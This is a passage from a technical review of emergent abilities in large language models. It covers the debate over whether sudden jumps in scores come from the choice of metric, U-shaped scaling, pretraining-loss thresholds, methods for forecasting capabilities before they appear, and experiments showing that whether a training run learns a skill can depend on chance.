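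Wei and colleagues still called the six abilities emergent, and their data give some support for this. On the three tasks that required a written answer (arithmetic with modified rules, unscrambling words, and converting the International Phonetic Alphabet, or IPA, into ordinary spelling), the loss curve had an "elbow" at the model size where the score began to rise sharply, so even this continuous measure improved faster from there. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers moved together for small models and separated at a certain size, and the score rose as they separated. This separation is a change in the models' probabilities, so it does not depend on a scoring threshold.

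They also tried metrics that give partial credit. On three BIG-bench tasks with written answers, the jump came at the same model size under every metric available, including BLEU and ROUGE, which reward overlap with a reference text, and BLEURT, which uses a trained model to grade answers. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that partial credit does not make a metric linear. BLEU multiplies the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so an answer with no matching run of four can score zero. In their simulations, both BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, a variant of ROUGE, changed sharply when the error rate per token changed only slightly. This weakens much of the evidence that people cite for jumps under "continuous" metrics, including GPT-3's leap in translation quality, which Steinhardt measured with BLEU. The simulations do not cover BLEURT or explain the elbows in the loss.

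### Wei's replies

In a blog post after the 2023 paper, Wei replied to the critics, arguing in part that exact match often measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but any partial credit for it would be arbitrary. Schaeffer and colleagues largely grant this, listing among their limitations that the best metric may depend on human preferences. The two sides are partly answering different questions. A user or a regulator cares about when a system starts to give correct answers, which can happen suddenly even if the underlying probabilities have been improving for a long time. Someone who wants to know whether training has changed qualitatively needs to look at the probabilities.

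Wei's second reply is that smooth curves on some tasks do not show that the curves are smooth on all tasks. Wei cites IPA transliteration, whose loss curve has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend, and describes the loss on modified arithmetic as only slightly smoother than the score. The kink is hard to explain as an effect of the metric, because the derivation assumes that loss is smooth. Some other transformation might straighten the curve, but a researcher who can choose one after seeing the data can straighten almost any rising curve. There is more reason to use loss, because models train on it and scaling laws describe it. If loss itself bends, the claim that the metric causes the jump is much weaker.

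Some critics instead attributed the jumps to the plot's logarithmic horizontal axis. Wei redrew GPT-3's arithmetic scores on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Developers also increase model size by multiples, about eightfold between PaLM models, so a logarithmic axis reflects the steps they take.

In the most practically important reply, Wei agreed that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it let someone forecast exact-match scores in a larger model, but had seen no substantial evidence in 2023 that anyone could do this. Wei and colleagues had falling loss curves for all six tasks and still could not predict where the scores would rise sharply.

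In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined each step in calculating a multiple-choice score, using five model families. They began with the log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write next. On one science exam, this log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options summed to 1, the share of questions above that threshold fell to about 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score changed little, but converting it to accuracy weakened the relationship further.

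Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how the model spreads probability among the wrong options, as well as how much it gives the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If the other three get 0.2 each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them gets 0.6, it doesn't. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that for a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on wrong ones could vary by orders of magnitude, and that these variations do not cancel out when averaged over questions. They conclude that continuous metrics such as the Brier score do not restore predictability on these tests. The 2023 paper had described the Brier curves as smooth, continuous and predictable. The later work treats predictability as separate from smoothness and continuity, and its view of predictability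 is much closer to Wei's.

### Scores that fall before they rise

Wei's favourite counterexample is a task on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then climbs steeply. Such cases came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. The organisers chose eleven winning tasks from more than eighty entries and tested them on models with up to 280 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then ran the tasks on PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Performance still declined with size on four of the tasks, but it fell and then rose on six and improved on one.

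They suggest, without having tested it, that each of these tasks contains a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Small models can't do either task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the easier task, so they score below the small ones, and large models learn to ignore it. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) gives an example from MMLU, a question that asks where heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave an average probability of 0.18 to the correct option and 0.29 to the option that would be correct without the word "doesn't".

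A U-shaped curve on exact match would contradict the derivation, because if p rises with model size, p^L rises too for any L. But ten of the eleven contest tasks use accuracy over a list of options. On these tasks, the probabilities of the correct answer and of a tempting wrong answer can both rise smoothly. If the wrong answer's probability rises faster at first and the correct answer's overtakes it later, accuracy falls and then recovers, although neither probability jumps. U-shaped scaling therefore shows that larger models can get worse before they get better, and that extrapolating from small models can mislead even about the direction of change, but it is weaker evidence that anything in the models changes abruptly.

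The data are also thinner than the phrase "spikes up" implies. The PaLM curves have four points, and Wei, Kim and colleagues warn that the largest model often scored no better than the smallest. On a task about negation, even the best model was close to chance. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. With one worked example, none of the eleven tasks still showed a steady decline, and when the example included written-out reasoning, models of every size solved a logical inference task almost perfectly. Wei's post also uses a curve that ends with GPT-4. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the contest's report, questions whether GPT-4 belongs in the same series as the earlier models. If it doesn't, the final rise may come from changes other than size.

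Wu and Lo connect these curves to ordinary jumps. They tested 56 language models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by how well models below the threshold had done on them. For each question, they took the model's probability for the correct option, rescaled so that the options summed to 1, and penalised its squared distance from 1. On the hardest questions, performance fell with training compute and then rose. On the easiest, it rose, fell, and then rose again. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled, so the total looked flat. The overall score took off at about the point where performance on the easy questions began its final rise. Some of the contrast between the groups may come from the sorting itself, because grouping questions by the performance of small models puts those models' confident mistakes in one group and their lucky guesses in another.

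Their comparison of metrics is more relevant to the argument. On a test of questions in Persian, accuracy jumped but the continuous score rose smoothly, as Schaeffer and colleagues would predict. On MMLU and BIG-bench arithmetic, the continuous score rose sharply too.

### Producing a jump and explaining every jump

A choice of metric can produce a jump, which follows from the algebra and is demonstrated by the vision experiments. The body of the 2023 paper does not make the much stronger claim that metrics produce all the reported jumps, though its qualifications are less widely known than the word "mirage" in its title. Schaeffer and colleagues write in their limitations that nothing in the paper should be read as saying that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also leave room for a rival account in which the loss follows one power law up to some size and a different one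 beyond it, so that some abilities may really appear abruptly while others only seem to.

One clear case of a jump in a continuous measure is enough to refute the stronger claim, and there are several. The transliteration kink and the two tests from Wu and Lo are examples. Berti and colleagues describe another, in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text. A model memorised almost none of the biographies when their proportion was below a critical value, even after seeing each fact thousands of times, but began to learn them above that value. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds remained when Gu and colleagues measured loss on held-out text instead of correct answers. Du and colleagues report jumps under continuous scores in models they trained themselves, and Zhao and colleagues find two separate clusters of training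 runs even when they measure loss.

A harsh metric does not guarantee a jump, either. Sun and Wang (2025, also summarised by Berti and colleagues) analysed thousands of openly available models on twelve standard benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. Their sample mixes many model families and training methods, which would blur thresholds that differ between families, so it cannot rule out jumps within a family. It is still evidence against the idea that plotting benchmark scores against size will always show a jump.

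Recent reviews differ in how much of this evidence they consider. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the suddenness of emergent abilities contested, but repeats the 2023 argument that the underlying measures follow a smooth and predictable power law. That claim is too strong, given the kinks in the loss and the later findings on wrong answers. Berti and colleagues, by contrast, deny that the jumps "evaporate" at all, which gives too little weight to the Persian questions and the hidden successes of the small GPT-3 models. Barez and colleagues hold that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all, which best fits the evidence.

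No one can yet say how many of the jumps come from the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored two arithmetic tasks and a handful of LaMDA tasks, while Wei and colleagues had labelled 67 BIG-bench tasks as emergent. The metric probably accounts for most of the steep rise in GPT-3's arithmetic scores between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, but it does not account for most of the rise in transliteration. For most of the other tasks on Wei and colleagues' list, nobody has published continuous scores from enough model sizes to tell.

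## Pretraining loss as the threshold, and attempts at forecasting

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted task scores against pretraining loss, a model's average cross-entropy on its training text. This changes the horizontal axis of an emergence curve, whereas the argument about metrics concerns the vertical axis. They concluded that models with the same loss get about the same scores, whatever their size, if the models share a training corpus, an architecture and a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). They also concluded that scores on some tasks stay at chance until the loss falls below a particular value.

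### Equal loss, equal scores

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on English and Chinese text. They trained the two smaller models on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. They tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on six kinds of task, each in both languages.

| Kind of task | English test | Chinese test | When scores begin to improve |
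|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | From the start |
| Choosing a likely continuation | HellaSwag | ClozeT | From the start |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | From the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | From the start |
| School and professional exams | MMLU | C-Eval | Below a loss of about 2.2 |
| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | Below a loss of about 2.2 |

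On each test, the points from all three models lie on one curve. Du and colleagues then trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. The final scores of these models also lay mostly on shared curves. A large model partway through training should therefore have the same abilities as a small model at the end of training if both have reached the same loss.

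There is less evidence that the models share a threshold than that they share a curve. None of the 28 smaller models rose above chance on the exams or the word problems, so only three models show where the rise begins. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) adds some support. In that paper, checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters also scored alike on MMLU and GSM8K at equal loss.

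Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score is harder to interpret because it improved even before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. With four options, a model that gives each one 0.25 scores 0.75, while a model that gives 0.7 to a random option and 0.1 to each of the others scores 1.02 on average. A model can therefore improve from 1.02 to 0.75 just by becoming less sure of its guesses. In Du and colleagues' models, the score stayed at 0.75 or higher until the loss fell below the threshold. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found when they rescored LaMDA with the Brier score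 may also have come from the models becoming less sure of their guesses.

Once the loss falls below the threshold, scores climb gradually as it falls further. The data from Du and colleagues therefore show a bend in the curve rather than a sudden jump from guessing to competence.

### What the loss axis explains and leaves open

Du and colleagues propose to call an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Their definition leads back to the older one through the scaling law. For a fixed number of training tokens, the loss of a model with N parameters is

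L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the floor. If an ability appears at a loss of η, it appears at a model size of

N* = N₀·(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Because α is small, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in model size. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, and no floor on the loss, a task whose loss threshold is 10% lower needs a model with four times as many parameters. An improvement that is gradual when plotted against loss can also fall between two neighbouring models in a published series and look like a jump.

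Pretraining loss helps explain why thresholds in parameters or compute differ between model families. A developer can use the same compute to train a larger model or to train on more text, and the two choices generally give different losses. Du and colleagues point to Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. They attribute this to more training tokens and better data filtering.

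However, this is hard to turn into a single threshold for all models. Loss depends on the tokenizer and on how predictable the text is, so a loss of 2.2 on one corpus is not equivalent to 2.2 on another. Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model's loss on the same public text. Snell and colleagues did this for two OpenLLaMA series that differed only in their training data. The second series rose above chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, so the training data affected the ability in a way that loss on the common text did not capture.

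Loss is an even weaker guide when models differ in more ways. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on general web text. The rank correlation with scores on six hard benchmarks averaged only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order. The models had also gone through different kinds of further training, so they don't meet the conditions that Du and colleagues set for their claim. The result therefore limits how widely that claim applies but doesn't refute it.

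Researchers also don't know why the exams and the word problems share a threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty matters. RACE and MMLU are both multiple-choice exams, but RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires outside knowledge. This could explain why MMLU scores rise later than RACE scores, but not why they rise at the same loss as scores on mathematical word problems. The scaling law doesn't explain this either, since it describes only average loss. Du and colleagues also mention grokking as a possible parallel. A model may already have fitted some patterns, such as addition, while it still fits the corpus as a whole poorly. They did not look inside the models for evidence of this.

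### Predicting accuracy in two steps

Du and colleagues could locate the threshold only because some of their models had passed it. A developer would like to know it in advance, for reasons beyond cost. Snell and colleagues argue that policymakers need time to prepare for models that can deceive people, help with biological weapons or act as malicious software agents. If small models score zero on a test for such an ability, the developer cannot tell from those scores whether the next model will have it, and may train that model before any safeguards are ready. Forecasting is also a practical way to test the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable. The claim is false for a given task if somebody can predict the rise in performance from models that still score at chance.

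The usual method has two steps. The forecaster first fits a scaling law to the loss ℓ on the task itself, for example the loss on the correct answers, as a function of training compute. The second step converts ℓ into accuracy, typically with an S-shaped logistic curve:

accuracy = chance + (top − chance) / (1 + e^(k(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

Here "top" is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, k is its steepness and ℓ₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway up. The forecaster reads the larger model's loss off the first curve and puts it into the second.

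This method works poorly for emergent abilities because models at chance lie on the flat part of the second curve, so their scores give almost no information about k or ℓ₀. Errors in the predicted loss also carry over into the predicted accuracy. If accuracy climbs 30 points over a tenth of a nat, an error of 0.03 nats in the loss puts the accuracy forecast off by 9 points. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, a 2026 paper, criticises the logistic method for assuming that one average loss is enough to predict every task. It instead trains a small transformer to predict task scores from the losses on individual tokens and the accuracies measured so far.

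Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, drop the intermediate loss. They found that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute on several popular benchmarks if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. The formula has the same form as the rough fit to GPT-3's addition scores. In tests with models of up to 17 billion parameters, it extrapolated better than the two-step method. But forecasters fit such laws to models that already score above chance, so the result applies mainly after a rise has begun.

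Multiple-choice tests are harder to forecast because, as Schaeffer and colleagues identified in 2024, accuracy also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. These tended to rise with the probability of the right option as compute increased, so they may be predictable too. But forecasting their average would not be enough, since the model can choose wrongly if just one wrong option has a high probability. A forecaster would have to extrapolate the probability of every option on every question separately, which Schaeffer and colleagues left to later work.

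*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) tested the method's reliability by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier experiment, in which Gadre and colleagues had related task scores to pretraining loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, was too noisy to fit, showed no trend or broke through suddenly. The choice of text for measuring loss could also change which pretraining corpus looked better. On CoQA, a test of questions in conversation, models trained on one corpus looked better when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, but models trained on another did when they measured it on computer code.

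The 39% figure describes how well a simple curve fits, not how often forecasts succeed. Some of the irregularity also comes from the experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from a second group. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in one experiment but improved steadily in the other. The first group had used fewer answer options. On another task, the second group's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal a trend visible in the first group's data. Lourie and colleagues' results are a good reason to check each task before trusting a forecast, but they do not show that most tasks are inherently unpredictable.

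### Getting a signal from models at chance

Snell and colleagues made the task easier for small models by finetuning them, that is, training them further on examples of the task. Finetuned models rose above chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt, and more finetuning data moved the rise further towards weaker models. If E is the loss at which the rise begins, the score is

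score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

which is flat at B while the loss L is above E and climbs in a straight line below it. They then modelled how E changes with the number of finetuning examples D:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + c

By extending this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, they could estimate where the rise would begin without finetuning.

They fitted the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and tested it against the 7-billion and 13-billion versions. The predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one on all four benchmarks. When they removed the better checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed, they could still predict the rise on MMLU from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model above chance. The factor was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9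 for CommonsenseQA.

An error of 0.1 nats matters, as another of their forecasts shows. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted that accuracy would start to rise after the loss fell by about another 0.15 nats, which they converted to a model size of 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 billion to 500 billion. At that rate, 0.1 nats corresponds to a nearly threefold difference in model size. They had no larger Llama 2 model to test the prediction on.

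Other researchers leave the small model unchanged and measure how well it predicts a solution it did not write. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) had a strong model write out its reasoning, then computed a 1-billion-parameter model's loss on that text, giving more weight to tokens to which the strong model gave high probability. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the small model's accuracy was noisy and tended to fall during training, but its loss on the task improved smoothly. The weighted loss predicted the accuracy of 13-billion and 32-billion-parameter models on six benchmarks with an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

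That error is small, but Koh and colleagues fitted the relationship to some of the large models' own scores and predicted the rest, so it doesn't show how well the method would forecast before anyone had trained a large model. The method is more useful for comparing datasets. With a 7-billion-parameter target, a relationship fitted on one dataset carried over to another, so a developer can train one large model and then test further datasets on small ones. Finetuning the small model first, as Snell and colleagues did, was among the weakest predictors in Koh and colleagues' comparison, although it was designed to locate a threshold, not to predict exact scores.

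Patel and colleagues also give the model a worked solution, but collect 80 statistics on its predictions, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's top few choices. They used early checkpoints to predict accuracy later in training, after 18 times as much compute. Their error was roughly half that of forecasts based on loss or compute.

The longest successful extrapolation from models near zero is from November 2026. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models varying amounts of help with each problem. In one version, the model sees the first part of a worked solution. In another, it sees the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third, a stronger "teacher" model that has the solution influences each token that the tested model writes. Accuracy rose smoothly as the help increased, even for models that scored near zero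 without it, and extra help acted much like extra scale. They captured both effects in one formula, where C is the logarithm of training compute and H is the amount of help:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

F is the floor for weak models, and A and B are the upper and lower limits of the S-shaped curve. Since C and H are added inside σ, more help moves the curve towards smaller models without changing its shape. The forecaster fits the formula at many levels of help and then sets H to zero.

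They tested this on Delphi, an open series of models trained by one recipe with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Without help, every model below 10²² FLOPs solved 2% of GSM8K or less, and the largest solved 25.9%. With hints from a teacher, a formula fitted to models of at most 10²⁰ FLOPs predicted the score of the largest model, which used a thousand times more compute, to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points. Across this series and several families of finished models, on GSM8K and two harder tests, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

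This evidence is limited because the forecasts reconstructed known scores, and only Delphi was a series built for studying scale. Accuracy also depended on repeated training runs. The average error on Delphi was 3.3 points when van Adrichem and colleagues averaged over several seeds, but 10.2 with one run at each compute level. The main results leave out cases where every model scored zero, so they are weak evidence about false alarms. The method also needs a correct worked solution for every problem, and nobody has yet tested it on dangerous capabilities.

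Even so, the result weakens the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable. The evidence of successful forecasts that Wei found lacking in 2023 now exists for GSM8K, and it comes from models that scored practically zero on it. Part of what Wei called unpredictability was a lack of signal in the ordinary test, which a better test corrected. Researchers still can't forecast an ability that they haven't thought to test.

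### Smooth trends and sudden rises between releases

Current models show both smooth and sudden progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

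The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

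ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, is a single benchmark on which scores rose sharply. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July, according to ARC Prize's leaderboard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard setup in September, and calls the model a "step-function change". By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on that setup, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

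Scores near 100% come from a second setup, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with this setup and 62.7% with the standard one. Comparing the 99.9% with July's 7.78% would therefore mix progress in models with a change in the software around them.

The two trends are compatible. At METR's rate of doubling, time horizons grow nearly fivefold in the eight months from March to November. A time horizon summarises tasks of many lengths, so a model can begin to succeed at different tasks at different times without changing the overall trend. If the tasks in a benchmark are about equally hard, a model may become able to do most of them at about the same time. BIG-bench showed the same difference between averages and individual tasks.

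Neither trend is evidence of emergence with scale, because both are plotted against release date. A new model may differ from its predecessor in training data, training methods and how long it reasons before answering, as well as in size. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Because computers can easily check answers in these areas, developers have targeted them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

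Reasoning effort alone can change a model's score greatly. On the standard setup, ARC Prize measured the same trained model, GPT-6 Astra, at 17.5% with low effort and 62.7% with maximum effort. To measure how much of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 comes from scale, researchers would need a series of models like Delphi, trained with one recipe at many sizes and tested at a fixed level of effort.

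## The view that chance decides which runs succeed

In nearly every published scaling curve, each point comes from a single training run. OpenAI published results for one GPT-3 model at each size, and nobody knows how the 13-billion-parameter version would have scored on addition if it had started from different random parameters. Zhao and colleagues argue that for some abilities the score could be completely different. In their view, the jumps are real because a training run either produces such a skill or doesn't, but the size at which a published curve jumps may have no special significance. Larger models are more likely to learn the skill, and this probability mostly rises gradually with size.

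### Five sizes, one run each

Suppose a run either learns a skill completely and scores 100%, or fails to learn it and scores 0%. Suppose also that the probability of success rises evenly over five model sizes.

| Model size | Probability of success | Mean score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 50% | 0% and 100% equally |
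| 4 | 0.7 | 70% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 90% | 100% |

The mean rises by 20 points at every step, while the most common score jumps once, around the third size. A developer who trains one model per size sees only five individual results instead of these two columns, and each result is a success or a failure by chance, with odds that change with size. There is a 57% chance that the results are one or more failures followed by one or more successes, which would look like a typical emergent ability, and the jump could come at any of four places. There is a 41% chance that some model fails after a smaller one has succeeded, and a 2% chance that all five get the same result.

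If this view is right, curves should often fall back after rising. Zhao and colleagues think it explains why scores on some BIG-bench tasks go up and down as models grow. The view doesn't fit GPT-3's addition scores, because the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8%, which is neither a clear failure nor a clear success.

### Hundreds of runs on addition and counting

Zhao and colleagues measured the odds directly by training small transformers on two tasks that take little enough compute to repeat hundreds of times. Both tasks test length generalization, the ability to solve longer problems than any in the training data. In the first, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add numbers of 40 digits. They wrote the answer backwards, starting with the units, and the problems included markers showing which digits belong together. In the second, the models saw two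 numbers, such as 5 and 9, and had to count from the first to the second. The training sequences had up to 30 numbers and the test sequences had 60. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models of each size on addition and 250 on counting, and varied the number of layers and heads per layer separately.

When the researchers drew each scaling curve from runs with the same seed number, some curves jumped and others rose almost in a straight line. On the counting task, seed 93 had the highest breakthroughness and seed 205 the highest linearity, although both used the same data and settings. Sharing a seed number creates no meaningful relation between the initial parameters of models of different sizes, so each curve is effectively a random draw of one run per size.

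The curves vary because the scores at many sizes are bimodal, with one cluster of runs that generalize to longer sums and another that do badly. A curve jumps when one point comes from the low cluster and the next from the high one. On addition, the most common score jumped at a certain size, but the mean rose more smoothly, as did the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs.

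The exception was the step from two layers to three, where the high cluster suddenly appeared. When Zhao and colleagues varied width instead, it appeared at two heads per layer. They take these to be the minimum capacity for the task. At both points most runs still failed, and success became the most common outcome only in larger models. Success therefore becomes possible at one threshold and usual at a higher one, and researchers who train only one model per size will tend to find the higher one. On the counting task, no one-layer model succeeded on the long sequences, however wide it was, although all were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on.

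The minimum capacity is a sharp effect of scale, much like the one Wei and colleagues had in mind, but it occurs at a smaller model size than a typical curve would suggest. It is hard to say how sudden the effect is, because a model can only have a whole number of layers.

Mean accuracy on counting also followed a U-shaped curve, falling and then recovering as Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer models. Among runs with more than 50% accuracy, however, the mean rose throughout, so the dip came from a fall in the number of successful runs. Wei, Kim and colleagues gave a different explanation for the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, that a distractor misleads medium-sized models. No one has trained enough large models on those tasks to find out whether chance also affects the results.

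### What the other two positions get right

If Zhao and colleagues are correct, Wei and colleagues are right that models gain abilities abruptly, but wrong to treat the size at the jump as the size an ability requires. A smaller model might have learned the same skill with a luckier start. A developer who tests a small model and finds no dangerous abilities has therefore learned only about that training run. In a summary for general readers, Zhao and colleagues warn against using a single model to judge what models of its size can do.

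On this view, Schaeffer and colleagues are right that something smooth underlies the jumps. They look for it in each model's probability of a correct answer, whereas Zhao and colleagues find it in the odds of success across runs. The two accounts lead to different predictions about continuous metrics. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a harsh metric can split one broad cluster of models into two by pushing middling scores down to zero, and a gentler metric should merge them again.

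Zhao and colleagues tried this on addition. For each answer, they took the highest loss on any token, because mistakes are rare and averaging over all the tokens would hide them. They then averaged these values over the test problems and found that the runs still formed clusters. The measure is continuous, but a critic could object that it is almost as strict as exact match, since one badly predicted digit determines the result for the whole sum. Their experiments on language models are less open to this objection because they use ordinary loss.

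### Language models with a new last layer

Training a large model 80 times from scratch costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two finished models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the parameters of the last attention layer and of the output head, which turns the model's internal numbers into token probabilities, with random ones. Then they trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, and repeated this with 80 different sets of random parameters for each mixture. (An appendix gives 20 for the larger model.)

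When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to 0%. At 10%, they split into two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above. Once the share exceeded 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. The larger model's runs split in the same way at lower shares, and at 10% they all scored around 25% or higher.

The split in the smaller model at 10% also appeared in the loss. Zhao and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak, and got p < 0.001. Clusters among the low-scoring models were also visible in the loss but not in accuracy. The loss on the training text, by contrast, had a single smooth peak. This is some evidence against the idea that pretraining loss determines ability, although Du and colleagues made that claim about models trained from scratch, not repaired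 ones.

The models near 0% failed because they didn't produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions, and many models in the "successful" cluster had learned the format but were otherwise guessing. The two clusters therefore don't separate models that lack knowledge from models that have it. The jumps that Wei and colleagues recorded on MMLU start at chance level, 25%, where the successful cluster begins. The experiment is good evidence that learning an answer format can be a matter of luck, and the loss on the right answer would split for the same reason. It is much weaker evidence about whether luck decides what a model knows.

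Replacing one layer also differs from training a new model. All 80 runs inherit the same lower layers, and so most of the same knowledge, which removes much of the variation that separate pretraining runs might have. The short training, on the other hand, could exaggerate the differences between runs. If every run learns the format abruptly but at a different moment, stopping them all at the same step will produce two clusters. The experiment can't show whether the runs that failed would have caught up with more training.

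### Why runs would split into two groups

A possible explanation is that the training data allow more than one solution. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers. They kept the order of the data fixed and changed only the initial parameters. Every model learned to sort, but when they disabled the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly and the rest failed almost completely. Only the models that relied on both layers could sort much longer lists.

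Gatmiry and colleagues traced part of the difference to numbers close together. The models that used one attention layer failed even on short lists of consecutive numbers. Such lists are very rare among random lists of 16, so they hardly affect the training loss. Longer lists from the same range have smaller gaps between neighboring numbers, and a list of every number in the range has only gaps of 1. Two models can therefore be equally good on the training task but differ completely on longer lists.

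Gatmiry and colleagues could also steer a model towards either solution by choosing the scale of the initial parameters in each layer, so developers can influence the outcome. Runs don't always split neatly between the two solutions. On a task about making change with coins, the models covered a broader range, and the link between the type of solution and success on longer problems was weaker.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (*Sometimes I am a Tree*, 2024) found a similar case in grammar when they trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that instead moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions fitted both rules, so only new sentences could show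 which one a model had learned.

Qin and colleagues trained models with 50 seeds on each mixture of data. The runs that stabilized scored either 0% or 100% on the new sentences, while others swung between the two rules throughout training. The data largely determined how likely a run was to learn the correct rule. When the researchers left out sentences with a clause in the middle, like the one about the unicorn, all 50 runs failed to learn it.

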